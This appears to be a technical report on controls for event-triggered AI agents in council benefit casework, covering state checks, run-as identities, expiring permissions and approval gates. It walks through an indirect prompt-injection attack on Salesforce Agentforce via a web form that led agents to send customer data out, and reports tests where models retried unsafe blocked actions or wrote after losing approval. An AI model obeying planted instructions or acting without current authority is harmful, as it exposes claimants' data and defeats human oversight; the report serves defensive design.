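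A more selective approach treats a new version as a reason to recheck the proposed action. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100, and then waits for approval. If the limit falls to £90, the software keeps the proposed refund. If the customer's display name changes, the software updates the name and continues. If someone corrects the record to show that the product wasn't defective, the agent has to plan again. If the limit falls to £50, or another worker has already paid the refund, the software blocks the action.

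Lyu and colleagues tested this in 210,000 runs, which repeated 15 scripted changes. A plain version check sent back all 84,000 actions that were still safe for replanning, while the selective method sent back none of them and released no unsafe action. No language model took part, and the developers wrote all the conditions themselves, so the test shows that the method works when the conditions are right, but not how often people would write the right ones.

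### Conditions nobody wrote down

Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards that their predicate checks didn't cover. The predicate check allowed the unsafe action in every trial.

| Hazard that arose after the agent read the record | Location of the change | Predicate check | Version check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone promoted a newer snapshot | Same record | Allowed | Blocked |
| The approval for granting a role expired | Same record | Allowed | Blocked |
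| Another replacement of the same credential began | Same record | Allowed | Blocked |
| Another job began using the file due for deletion | Another table | Allowed | Allowed |
| The quota for extra computing power ran out | Another table | Allowed | Allowed |

A version check can catch a hazard that nobody foresaw, as long as the hazard changes the record the check covers. This is an advantage in casework, where the decisive fact may be a sentence that no designer expected. The sixteen infrastructure operations depend on a few clear fields, such as whether a job's status is "failed", so predicate checks probably did better on them than they would on benefit claims. The researchers also wrote both the checks and the program that scored them, although they built the two separately.

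Missing or incorrect conditions cause similar errors. When Zheng and colleagues removed the policy condition, which tests whether the action is permitted, 8.0% of decisions on the models' proposals led to unsafe actions. The figure was 6.4% without the condition on operational status and 4.0% without the test for whether someone had already carried out the action. Applying the conditions to the wrong record was worse, at 13% to 15% depending on the model, so even correct conditions are of little use if the software checks them against another claimant's file.

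Lyu and colleagues found no safety margin either. When they randomly deleted 10% of the links between crucial facts and the actions that relied on them, almost exactly 10% of unsafe actions went through. In *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, Shu (2026) built a check that stopped the kinds of invalid change it was designed to cover, but 25% of a wider set of 2,560 attacks still succeeded.

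Checks on writes can also miss outdated information held by an agent that only reads. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a case in which one agent wrote a support ticket twice, and another read the first version and handed the work on. The agent that read the ticket wrote nothing, so the software never checked whether its information was still current. The council would have the same problem if one agent read version 17 and told another that the claimant "earns £2,400 a month". The handover should include the version number so that the software can check it when the receiving agent acts.

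The choice between the two checks should depend on the action. For suspending a benefit, a version check on the whole claim is better, because an unnecessary block only means one more run and a short delay, while a wrong suspension leaves someone without their rent money. For filing a notice, a predicate check is enough. A busy record may need a predicate check on the fields and a version check on the notes.

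### Version numbers, confidence and refusals

A version check requires the version number of the record the agent read. The software can save this number when it supplies the record, or the model can include it in its proposal. Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods on 3,456 proposals from three small models. They found that 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe action when the models supplied the number, and none did when the software kept it.

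The errors occurred when a model miscopied the version number. If the council's agent reads version 17 but writes "18" in its proposal, and the caseworker's note then creates version 18, the numbers match and the suspension goes ahead. Phi-4-mini got the number wrong in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions were unsafe. Qwen and Gemma models copied the number much more reliably, and their rates were 1.1% or lower across all the tests. Frontier models would presumably do well too, but even perfect copying would only match what the software can do by itself.

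The models' confidence scores separated safe actions from unsafe ones about as well as chance, and 87% of their proposals fell in the top tenth of the confidence scale. Two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, did no better. An agent that has read only version 17 of a record has no information about version 18, so its confidence can't reflect the change, however good its judgement. The probability in the expected-cost rule can't reflect it either.

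When an action is blocked, the agent has to decide what to do next. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different explanations for 1,839 blocked actions. Every block followed a harmful change, so retrying the action was always wrong.

| What the refusal told the agent | Agents that tried again |
| --- | --- |
| The version has changed, with a copy of the record that may be out of date | 48.2% |
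| The version has changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A safety condition has failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, and the current value | 1.6% |

The biggest reductions in retries came from supplying the current record and explaining that the action was no longer safe. Naming the condition reduced retries by a further 3.6 percentage points, less than the five points the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful difference. The worst model, Llama-3.2-3B, retried 86.7% of the time when told that the version had changed and shown the current record, but only 13.3% of the time when told that a condition had failed. The models had roughly three to eight billion parameters and ran in compressed form, so these percentages are weak evidence of how current frontier models would behave.

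Retries matter more with a version check than with a predicate check. An agent that re-reads the record now has version 18. If it misunderstands the caseworker's note and proposes the suspension again, the version check will pass because the record has not changed since the second reading. A predicate check will block the suspension as long as the condition fails.

An older version of Microsoft's guide shows the error that Dataverse returns after a failed version check. The error reports only that the existing record's version doesn't match the one provided, which is close to the least effective explanation in the experiment. The software around the agent should add the current record and a list of what has changed, as the file-sharing system mentioned above does. Its refusals include the current content, the differences since the agent's last read, and any other files the agent relied on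 that are now out of date.

### Conditions that span several tables or systems

Both checks missed the file in use and the exhausted quota because the relevant fact was in another table. An obvious repair is to include that table in the predicate check. Zheng and colleagues tried this for file deletion by adding a condition that no other job was using the file, with 100 trials for each method and timing. The new condition blocked every deletion when another program had already saved a reference to the file. But if the other program was still saving the reference when the deletion began, the file was deleted in all 100 trials.

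This happened because a database command can work from a snapshot taken when the command starts. The new reference wasn't in the snapshot, so the condition appeared to hold. The successful repair made both programs lock the file's record before doing anything else. The deleting program then had to wait until the other program finished, and it looked for references in a new command, with a new snapshot. None of the 100 overlapping trials ended in an unsafe deletion, and the typical time for a deletion rose only from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

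The repair works only because it changes both programs. Suppose the council forbids suspensions while a claimant has an open appeal, and its appeals team records appeals in a separate table. If the agent locks the claim and then checks for an appeal, the appeals software can still save a new one unless it takes the same lock. Someone therefore has to find every program that can add an appeal, including the online form and any bulk import, and make each one take the lock. This is likely to be far more work than writing the check.

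Shared totals cause a similar problem. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, describe a team that has spent 9 of its daily limit of 10 credits. Two agents, each transferring 1 credit from a different account, check the total at the same time. Both find room for the transfer and go ahead, so the team spends 11. A version check on either account would have found nothing wrong, because each agent changed a different account. A council could overspend a hardship fund in the same way if £500 remained and two agents each awarded £400.

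Peng and Wu also ran 256 competing transfers against a budget with room for 50. About 80 went through when the check and the transfer were separate, but exactly 50 did when the software locked the budget during both steps. The software only needs to lock the affected budgets. In another test, with 10 milliseconds of work per transfer, this allowed 86 transfers a second, compared with 53 for a single lock on the whole system. For longer waits, such as for a manager to approve an award, the software can reserve the £400 in advance so that other work can continue without spending it.

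Coordination is hardest when the relevant fact is in another system. Lyu and colleagues tested a refund whose limit changed elsewhere just after the check. When the final transaction checked only the order's version, it allowed the invalid refund in all 100 repetitions. When it also checked the refund policy's version, it rejected all 100. Zheng and colleagues tried asking a separate service for permission just before the write. They withdrew permission between the two steps in 9.1% of all decisions, and the unsafe action went ahead every time. When they timed the withdrawals at random, unsafe actions went ahead in at most 0.5% of decisions.

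One solution is to keep the permissions in the same database as the claim, so a single transaction can test both. Another is for the other system to issue a lease, which guarantees that a fact won't change for a short, fixed time. Both require the other system's owner to cooperate. The tax authority, for example, is very unlikely to delay an employer's correction because a council's agent is about to write to someone.

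Letters leave a gap between the state check and posting, because a mailing service can't check the claim when it posts a letter. The council can run the check when it records the decision to send the letter, and have the mailing service collect the letter within seconds. But a caseworker could still save a new note in those seconds, or while the letter is on its way. Where a gap like this remains, the council should let an agent act alone only if staff could easily correct a mistake.

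## Permission to act when nobody asked

A state check can confirm that a benefit claim hasn't changed since the agent read it, but not that anyone at the council has decided to let an agent suspend benefits. When a trigger starts the agent without a caseworker's request, the agent's authority to act has to come from an earlier decision. The software doesn't always record who made that decision or whether it still applies.

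### Access, permission and accountability

An agent has technical access if its account can carry out the action. It has standing permission if someone with the authority to allow that type of action has done so in advance. Accountability means a named person has to explain the action and correct it if it was wrong.

The council could easily give its agent the access to do things nobody has permitted. Suppose the head of benefits agrees that the agent may open reviews. To open one, the agent has to change a claim's status from "in payment" to "under review", so an administrator gives its account write access to the status field. But "suspended" is another value of the same field, so the agent can now suspend anyone's benefit. Nobody has agreed to that, and the database would log the suspension as an ordinary edit.

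Giving an agent permission without access is a less serious mistake than giving it access without permission. If the head of benefits has approved sending letters but the agent's account can't reach the mailing service, the run fails and somebody complains. Access without permission can go unnoticed for years because everything appears to work.

In Australia, software that followed fixed rules kept cancelling job seekers' payments automatically after the law stopped permitting it. Until April 2022, the law said that officials must reduce or cancel the payments of job seekers who persistently missed appointments or other obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the software stayed the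 same. Once an official recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse, the system cancelled the payment automatically. This affected 964 people before the employment department paused these cancellations in July 2024, and the Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful.

The law treats a decision by an authorised computer program as a decision by the department's secretary, so the secretary was formally accountable. But the department's policy team thought the lawyers understood how the automation worked, and the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the amendment implied. Quality checks also missed the error. Making an official accountable by law is of little use unless somebody has the job of comparing the software with the rules.

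A manager may not have the legal power to give an agent some permissions. According to the Ombudsman's guidance, the courts haven't settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally. The Ombudsman advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating a discretionary decision. The council would need similar advice about the law that applies to it before letting an agent suspend benefits.

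### Whose account the agent uses

The agent runs with the access rights of a user account, called its run-as identity. This account determines what the agent can reach and often whose name appears in the log. The council has three main options for it.

| Run-as identity | Access during the run | Name in the log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The administrator who built the agent | Everything the administrator can reach, probably including every claim | The administrator, who may be asleep |
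| The person whose edit fired the trigger | Different from run to run | Perhaps a caseworker who only added a note |
| A service account created for the agent | A fixed set of rights chosen by the council | The agent |

Using the builder's account is convenient because it works immediately. Copilot Studio's event triggers have traditionally run this way, and Microsoft warns builders in a training exercise that the agent performs all its actions "as you". In a post on common agent setup mistakes, Microsoft (2026) warned that everyone who uses such an agent inherits the builder's permissions. This also weakens separation of duties, the principle that no one person should control every step of a sensitive process. Copilot Studio now uses the end user's credentials for an agent's tools by default and warns builders who change this setting.

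In Elastic's search and monitoring software, which also keeps case records, a run started by an event uses the account of the person who caused the event by default. According to Elastic's *Workflow authorization*, a run started by a comment on a case uses the commenter's access rights. This stops people from using the agent to do things they couldn't do themselves. But the commenter didn't ask the agent to act, so a caseworker who typed "redundancy pay" into the notes could appear in the log as the person who suspended the benefit.

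The agent's access would also vary for irrelevant reasons. A run started by a manager correcting a phone number would have many more rights than one started by a trainee's note. The £2,400 notice comes from a payroll feed, whose account belongs to no person and should be able to do little except add notices. A run started by that notice would lack the access the agent needs, and someone would be tempted to widen the feed's rights.

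ServiceNow's *Building AI Agents Guide* says that builders can also take the user for a record-based trigger from a column in the record, a fixed setting or a script. Its sample script picks the person assigned to the record, or a fixed account if nobody is assigned. The assigned person might be on holiday when the agent runs. An earlier version of ServiceNow's *Add a trigger to an agentic workflow* explains that a script can choose any user record as the identity shown in the logs, so a name in the logs doesn't prove that the person did anything.

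A service account gives a clearer record. Workday's *Agent Security* describes separate accounts for an agent that acts for a user and one that starts from an event or a schedule. When the agent acts for a user, it can do only what both the user's permissions and its own skills allow, and the log lists both of them. When it starts by itself, it uses its own permissions and the log lists only the agent.

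Administrators decide how much access the account has. ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent* warns that a dedicated "AI user" could have more access than the person who would otherwise have started the agent. When an agent runs as a person, ServiceNow can restrict it to an approved list of that person's roles, but its *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* says that this restriction doesn't apply to an AI user.

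Elastic also lets workflows run under service accounts. If the account lacks a right the workflow needs, the run fails instead of falling back on a user's access, and the log records "Triggered by" and "Run as" separately. Connections to outside systems use their own stored credentials, so even if a council restricts the agent's account, the agent could still email anyone its mail connection allows. A workflow can also start another workflow, which doesn't inherit the first one's service account. If a manager starts the first by hand, the second runs with the manager's rights unless it has its own service account.

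A service account with narrow rights is the best of the three options for the council. The council could restrict the rights further by giving each run a short-lived credential that covers only one claim. GitLab's *Enable SAs to run system-triggered Duo flows without composite identity* describes a similar arrangement for software development, with a credential that lasts an hour, a check of project membership before each autonomous run, and an unchangeable record of the kind of event that started the run. The council still has to name a person to answer claimants' complaints.

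### Does turning on a trigger authorise every later run?

One could argue that the council has already consented to every run of the trigger, because an administrator turned it on knowing that it would run whenever its condition held, and nobody has turned it off. People accept this reasoning elsewhere. A tenant who sets up a standing order consents to the June payment without giving a new instruction in June. If consent in advance never counted, every action would need a request.

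The argument assumes that whoever turned on the trigger was entitled to allow its actions. In ServiceNow, adding a trigger requires an AI administrator role. That is a technical job, and the administrator may have no authority over benefit decisions. Turning on the trigger is good evidence of permission only if the head of benefits approved it first.

It also assumes that this person could foresee what they were agreeing to. A standing order has a fixed payee and usually a fixed amount. Filing payroll notices is similarly predictable, because one case is much like another. Interpreting a notice and choosing a response are harder to foresee, and the council probably wasn't thinking of redundancy pay when it set the £1,500 threshold. Managers also delegate to caseworkers without foreseeing every case, but a caseworker has training, legal duties and a manager to consult when a case looks odd.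 The council has to give an agent explicit limits that a caseworker would already understand.

The agent can change after the council has agreed to use it, since a vendor may replace the model or an administrator may edit the instructions. Ding and colleagues describe a security design for tools in which a grant of access becomes invalid if someone silently redefines the tool. An agent's permission should likewise lapse after a material change. Ding and colleagues also summarise research on how routine interactions can gradually make an agent less likely to ask for confirmation. For example, a stored preference for fast checkout can lead an agent to buy things without asking. Similarly, a council agent with a long-term memory could stop showing its letters to staff because they have always accepted them.

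Rule changes are the most serious problem for the argument. In Australia, nobody turned the cancellations off in April 2022, but not because officials had considered the new law and decided to continue them. Leaving a trigger on shows consent only if someone would have noticed a reason to turn it off.

A permission given on the council's behalf can reasonably outlast the manager who signed it, as a contract does. But the person who understood the agent has gone, and their access may remain. Elastic warns that deactivating a user or changing their role doesn't update the key stored with a workflow. The key keeps its old rights until someone saves the workflow again or turns it off and on. Microsoft describes "orphaned" agents that may continue to run and access data after their owners have left, often with outdated logic. Removing access can also cause problems. If an administrator deletes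 a role that an Elastic key depends on, the affected step fails but the list of workflows doesn't show the failure, so a council could miss weeks of reviews.

Ding and colleagues treat a trigger as "an executable commitment to act under a condition", and argue that the agent needs current authority each time it fires. An action that someone authorised last week may not be allowed today. By this standard, an agent that acts on an outdated trigger has failed, even if it acts promptly and remembers exactly what to do. The benchmarks they examined score whether an agent remembers a condition at the right moment, but not whether it still has authority to act on it. Of the 435 works in the survey, 72 dealt with authority, the fewest for any of the six properties of stored information it tracked. The survey isn't exhaustive, so the figure is only a rough guide to how neglected the subject is.

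Turning on a trigger therefore shows that someone consented once, to what they understood at the time. That may be enough for filing notices under a stable rule. For anything that affects a claimant, the council should record the permission separately and say when it expires.

### A permission that can end

A standing permission for the council's letters might look like this:

```
action       ask a claimant to explain a payment
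scope        payroll notices on claims in payment,
             one standard letter per notice
excludes     suspensions, and claims with an open appeal
granted by   head of benefits
owner        benefits operations manager
agent        review agent, version 6
relies on    the council's income-review rule
expires      31 March, or after 500 letters
lapses if    the rule or the agent changes,
             or the owner's post is vacant
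withdrawal   any team leader, with immediate effect
```

The scope prevents the council from treating permission to write to claimants as permission to suspend their benefits. The head of benefits grants the permission because that post has the authority, while the owner checks how the agent uses it and answers for mistakes. Listing the owner by post lets the permission stay in force when staff change, but the software should show the current holder's name and stop the agent if the post is vacant.

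An expiry date limits how long an outdated permission can last, but not how much the agent does in that time. If a bulk import caused 8,000 notices in one evening, a permission that ended at midnight could allow 8,000 letters. The limit of 500 would stop most of them. Ding and colleagues report a formal result that likewise limits the number of unauthorised operations rather than the time available for them, so the harm doesn't depend on how fast the agent works.

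Software can't usually detect a change in the law, so the permission should cite the rule it relies on. Staff who change the rule can then search for every permission that depends on it. Such a search might have led Australian officials to the automatic cancellation step in 2022, although somebody would still have had to run it and understand the result.

Withdrawing a permission has to block every route to the same action. After the Australian department paused cancellations in July 2024, another 45 people lost their payments under a different section of the law. The department didn't pause cancellations under that section until September. When the council withdraws a permission, the software must also stop runs in progress and letters still in the queue, so the state check should cover the permission as well as the claim. If there is no valid permission, the software should pass the case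 to a caseworker so that an expired permission doesn't lead to a missed action.

Withdrawing a permission should be easier than restoring it. The Ombudsman criticised the long delay between identifying the unlawful cancellations and pausing them. A team leader who notices a strange letter should be able to stop the agent at once, but only the head of benefits should be able to start it again.

This adds administrative work, and a manager with 40 permissions to renew each March may approve them without reading them. The council can reduce the number by requiring detailed permissions only for actions that affect people outside the council and covering routine filing with one broad permission. The fields listed in ServiceNow's guide to adding a trigger don't include an expiry date or accountable owner, so a council using ServiceNow may have to record them elsewhere.

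### Instructions planted in the record

Other people can still manipulate an agent that has valid permission to act. Claimants, landlords and employers can add text to a case record through emails, forms and scanned documents. A language model receives this text together with its instructions and has no fully reliable way to tell which sentences to obey. Security researchers use the term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions planted in material that a model will read later. For example, a claimant's email might contain an instruction to close the review. This differs from a false entry, which misleads the agent about the facts, although one email could contain both.

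Triggers make planted instructions more dangerous. An outsider who can cause the triggering event can in effect start the agent, choose when it runs and supply part of what it reads, with no staff member watching. Workday's rules about who may invoke an agent apply only when the agent acts for a user, so an event-driven agent's own permissions have to provide the protection.

In July 2025, the security company Noma Security reported a flaw of this kind in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10 and says it affected organisations using Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns submissions from a public web form into sales records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* describes how an attack would work. The attacker puts instructions in the form, and Salesforce stores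 them as customer data. When an employee later queries Agentforce, the agent processes the hidden instructions along with the employee's request. It could then send customer data to an expired web domain that was on Salesforce's list of approved addresses and that an attacker could buy cheaply.

Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by 8 September Salesforce had regained control of the domain and stopped agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. This closed the route by which data could leave, but it didn't stop planted text from influencing what an agent does inside the system. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* show that in August 2025 the company also began requiring human confirmation for several standard actions to reduce the risk of prompt injection, including updating a customer's contact details, resetting a password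 and adding a comment to a case. Confirmation is useful even for a comment, because it is a lasting change that another agent may read and treat as true.

Noma's attack needed an employee to query the agent. If a new web form submission had triggered the agent, the attacker wouldn't have had to wait for an employee to do so.

One defence is to mark where each piece of text came from and tell the model not to follow instructions from outsiders. This is worth doing, but a determined attacker can keep trying. Willison, a software developer who writes about language model security, argues that in security "99% is a failing grade". If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and would almost certainly succeed at least once in 500.

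Marks can also disappear when an agent summarises a claimant's email in the notes, because the next agent may see a note from a trusted council account. Ding and colleagues describe research showing that untrusted text can gain authority through summarisation. The software should therefore give a summary the lowest trust level of anything the agent read while writing it. Claimants' documents contribute to nearly everything in a benefit claim, so most notes would soon have a low level, and caseworkers would need a way to confirm individual facts. The council might also limit what it trusts a source for, relying on the payroll feed for an amount but ignoring any instruction in its free-text reference field.

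Narrow tools are a stronger defence because they still work when the model is fooled. Microsoft warns that if an agent chooses an email's recipient and content during the run, planted instructions could make it send internal data to an outsider. The council's letter tool could instead accept only a claim number and a notice number, and send a standard letter to the address on record. The agent then couldn't add another claimant's details or choose a different address. Restricting it to one claim at a time would also limit what it could reveal. The letter could still go to the wrong person if the address on record were changed, so the same agent shouldn't be able to change that address because an email told it to.

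An agent can misuse even a narrow tool, for example by using a perfectly restricted "close review" tool because a claimant's email told it to. The council should therefore add a rule that text from an outsider can't by itself cause an outward effect, such as a payment or a letter, or change a decision in the record. Ding and colleagues describe a system called CaMeL that separates the choice of steps from the data those steps use, so that untrusted text can't change what a tool is allowed to do. In the housing-benefit case, the agent would ask for an explanation because of the payroll notice and the council's rule. The claimant's reply could supply facts for the review but couldn't add a step such as "close the case".

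This makes the agent less flexible, and applying it too strictly would be unfair to claimants, who often know first why a payment arrived. Their messages should be able to delay an action that would harm them. If the claimant writes that the £2,400 was redundancy pay, the software can delay any suspension and send the message to a caseworker. The agent leaves the payment marked as unexplained until a document or the employer confirms the explanation. Someone could abuse this by sending a new message every week, so the council should allow one delay per notice, after which a caseworker decides.

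## Approval gates

An agent may have permission to write to claimants but not to suspend their benefit. For suspensions, the council can add an approval gate, a point at which the run stops until an authorised person accepts, edits or rejects the proposed action. Unlike standing permission, which covers a class of actions in advance, the person's decision at a gate covers only the proposed action.

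People also use "human oversight" for arrangements without an approval gate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Only the first arrangement is an approval gate, because the agent must wait for the person's approval.

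| Arrangement | What happens to a proposed suspension | What a caseworker can do about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval gate | It waits for a decision | Prevent it |
| Notification | It goes ahead and the caseworker gets a message | Reverse it, after reading the message |
| After-the-fact review | It goes ahead and someone may examine it weeks later | Correct the claim and improve the agent |
| On/off mode | The setting determines whether suspensions wait | Prevent it only if the mode includes a gate |

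A notification is enough when the agent files a payroll notice, because a caseworker can delete the entry. Microsoft's semi-autonomous mode adds approval gates, and its fully autonomous mode removes them. Either mode applies to the whole agent, so choosing one doesn't approve any particular letter.

### What the reviewer needs to see

An approval gate is useful only to the extent that the reviewer understands what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about agents that work on people's files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt was uninformative, because such prompts show a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The equivalent in case-management software would be a prompt that reads "Update status of claim 4471?" without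 mentioning that someone will lose their rent money as a result.

A better request for the council might look like this, with invented details:

```
action        suspend housing benefit on claim 4471 from 10 March
effect        stops £640 a month towards the claimant's rent
evidence      payroll notice: £2,400, one payment, paid on 3 March
missing       the type of payment
              any explanation from the claimant
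alternatives  ask the claimant to explain the payment
              file the notice and take no further action
record        version 17
```

The "missing" lines may be the most useful, since a reviewer who sees only the evidence for an action can easily assume there is nothing else to know. The alternatives matter because a choice between "approve" and "reject" makes the agent's proposal look like the only way to deal with the payment. Ordinary software should fill in the action and effect from the command it will execute, because the agent's own description could be wrong.

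*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this information helps. Eighty volunteers each approved or denied 12 actions proposed by an agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted instructions lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, then ask to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from. The researchers split the volunteers into four groups of 20 and gave each group a different amount of information.

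| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

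Most of the improvement came from providing the facts. Organising them around the effect seems to have helped further, but with so few people the difference could be chance (the 95% interval runs from 20 points better to 4 points worse). Organising the facts this way made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where both better-informed groups approved 7 of 30. Even with the best display, reviewers approved about one in four unsafe requests and took twice as long as those who saw only a short description.

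A clear summary can also mislead. In a separate test, the researchers' monitoring program, which traces where each file came from, raised an alert for 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported six as "unknown". A confidently worded summary would have given a reviewer no warning of the seven missed violations, so each statement needs a link to the document behind it.

### Why a click is not enough

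Suppose a team leader reads the request at version 17 and approves a letter asking the claimant to explain the payment. If the software stores only "approved", three things can go wrong. The caseworker may save the note about redundancy pay before the letter goes out, so the letter is sent at version 18 and asks a question the claimant has already answered. The agent may use the approval for a suspension instead of the letter. The mailing service may fail to confirm the letter, causing the run to start again and send the claimant a second copy.

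The software can prevent this by binding the approval to what the person decided:

```
approval   208, given by the benefits team leader
action     send the letter with this exact text
target     claim 4471, payroll notice 93
record     version 17
expires    5 p.m. on 6 March
uses       one
```

When the agent tries to send the letter, the software compares each line with the command and the current record. The action line has to cover the full content, because operations with the same name can have different effects. *Matoi* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a support operation called `resolve_case`, which issues a refund and notifies an internal help desk. If someone changed a setting so that the notification could go outside the company, the operation would still have the same name.

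The target line stops an approval for one claimant from being used on another. The version line works like the version check on a write, except that it uses the version the reviewer saw, which may be older than the one the agent read last. An approval still needs an expiry time, because facts outside the record, such as whether the claimant still has a job, can change without creating a new version.

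To keep an approval single-use, the software has to mark it as used in the same transaction that carries out the action. Otherwise, two copies of the agent may both find it unused and both act. The approval stays used even if the confirmation is lost. Wang points out that an agent that never hears whether a refund went through should look up what happened rather than assume it may pay again.

Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, describe approvals of this kind in use at MewDesign, a design-software company. Each approval is a receipt that records who approved what, for which target and version, and whether an agent has already used it. A person approved exact versions of five proposed code changes for testing, of which three went ahead and two stopped. In one case, new code arrived after the approval, and the system did not accept the old approval or test results. The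 sample is small and comes from the developers' own company, and the developers acknowledge that two agents could still collide between a check and a write.

### Five conditions for a valid approval

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories (vendors' notices about flaws they have fixed) for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, although nothing had changed since the approval. One product displayed a command but hid some of its arguments, and another accepted an approval for a file transfer on one machine as approval for a transfer on a different machine. In the other five, something changed after the approval, but the product still treated the approval as valid. For instance, a user approved a script, someone rewrote it, and the product ran the new version.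 Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so they show how approvals can fail but not how often they do.

Santos-Grueiro argues that an effect needs at least one complete justification that is valid at the moment it happens. The justification has five parts, which the council could apply to a suspension as follows:

| Condition | What must be true for the suspension |
| --- | --- |
| Live grant | The team leader has approved it and hasn't withdrawn the approval |
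| Current premises | The facts behind the approval still hold, such as the record being at version 17 |
| Completed dependencies | Any step that had to come first is finished, such as a second officer's check |
| Exact binding | The command is the approved one, for the same claim and date |
| Eligible path | Nobody has cancelled this run or replaced it with another |

All five must belong to the same approval. Santos-Grueiro gives an example in which approval 3 covers a support ticket at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version but later withdraws it. Approval 3 is still live. If the software checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version, approval 3 satisfies the first check and approval 4 satisfies the second. The software would then make a change at version 8 that no live approval covers.

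The remedy is to label every piece of evidence with the approval it belongs to and reject any combination that mixes approvals. If two managers have each approved the current version and one withdraws, the other's approval is still enough. This mixing appears only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, not in the 17 advisories, but the conditions for it could easily arise in a council with several team leaders.

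Santos-Grueiro then tested whether models would notice that they had lost their authority. Five models worked on 18 tasks, with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During the run, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The table shows how many runs finished the task with an unauthorised effect when the software didn't enforce the approval.

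| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The three stronger models almost always obeyed a notice but were much less consistent about checking for a change on their own. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in only 12. Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter refused some of the requests.

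When the service checked the approval as part of the write, there were necessarily no unauthorised effects, because the check and the scoring used the same rule. The check also blocked no legitimate writes in the runs without a change, which is more informative. Each model had 108 protected runs with a change. In 42 of them, the agent could fix the problem, for example by completing an unfinished step, and then finish. The models did so in 9 to 30 of those runs. In the other 66, the agent had to stop because the owner had withdrawn the approval or cancelled the run without a replacement.

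In some products, no improvement to the model would prevent unauthorized writes. LangChain's approval component shows the agent a record's state when it requests a write, waits for a person, and then makes the write without checking the state again or giving the model another turn. In 23 runs where something changed during the wait, LangChain made all 28 writes, though none had valid authority. In matched runs, an added check refused all 28. Ordinary tests of task success can miss this problem. On three tasks from a customer-service benchmark, the official scoring gave full marks to changes that agents made after losing permission.

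When approvals covered the whole record, the check blocked three or four writes per model because of a change to a field the agent had never read. In a council, each blocked write would mean asking the team leader again. The check also works only if the policy lists every relevant condition and no program can bypass it to write to the record. If approvals and claims are in separate systems, the approval service can issue a short-lived, single-use reservation for the exact action, but the reservation may remain valid for a moment after someone withdraws the approval.

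### Checking the route and the result

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) addresses the possibility that a run skips the gate. In its design, a separate program, not the agent, holds the password or key for the irreversible action and acts only if four conditions hold. The run must have passed the gate required for the route it took. The decision must rest on the rules and records in force when the transaction began. The content must be exactly what the person approved. Any old decision the software reuses, or automatic rule it applies, must be valid for this case.

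The design also covers a reviewer's edits to the proposal. If the team leader removes a sentence from the letter, the record stores digital fingerprints of the original, the change and the result, and the program sends only the result. Otherwise, the agent could send its first draft under an approval meant for the corrected version.

The researchers replayed 271,035 records of past decisions about computer code, translations and writing suggestions. The software reproduced the stored fingerprint in every case that had recorded content, so such records are at least feasible. They did not run the design in a live system, and the old records lacked proof of the reviewers' credentials. They tested the gates separately, on 999 artificial workflows.

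The replay also tested ways of skipping reviews. One rule skipped review for short, low-risk translations that passed some automatic checks. In about 63% of the cases it skipped, the human reviewers had made a different decision. A keyword search of all the disagreements over skipped translations found that people had improved clumsy wording the checks couldn't detect in some cases, but it left 86% unexplained. A rule that differs from reviewers this often is a poor replacement for them, although a disagreement doesn't prove that the translation was unacceptable.

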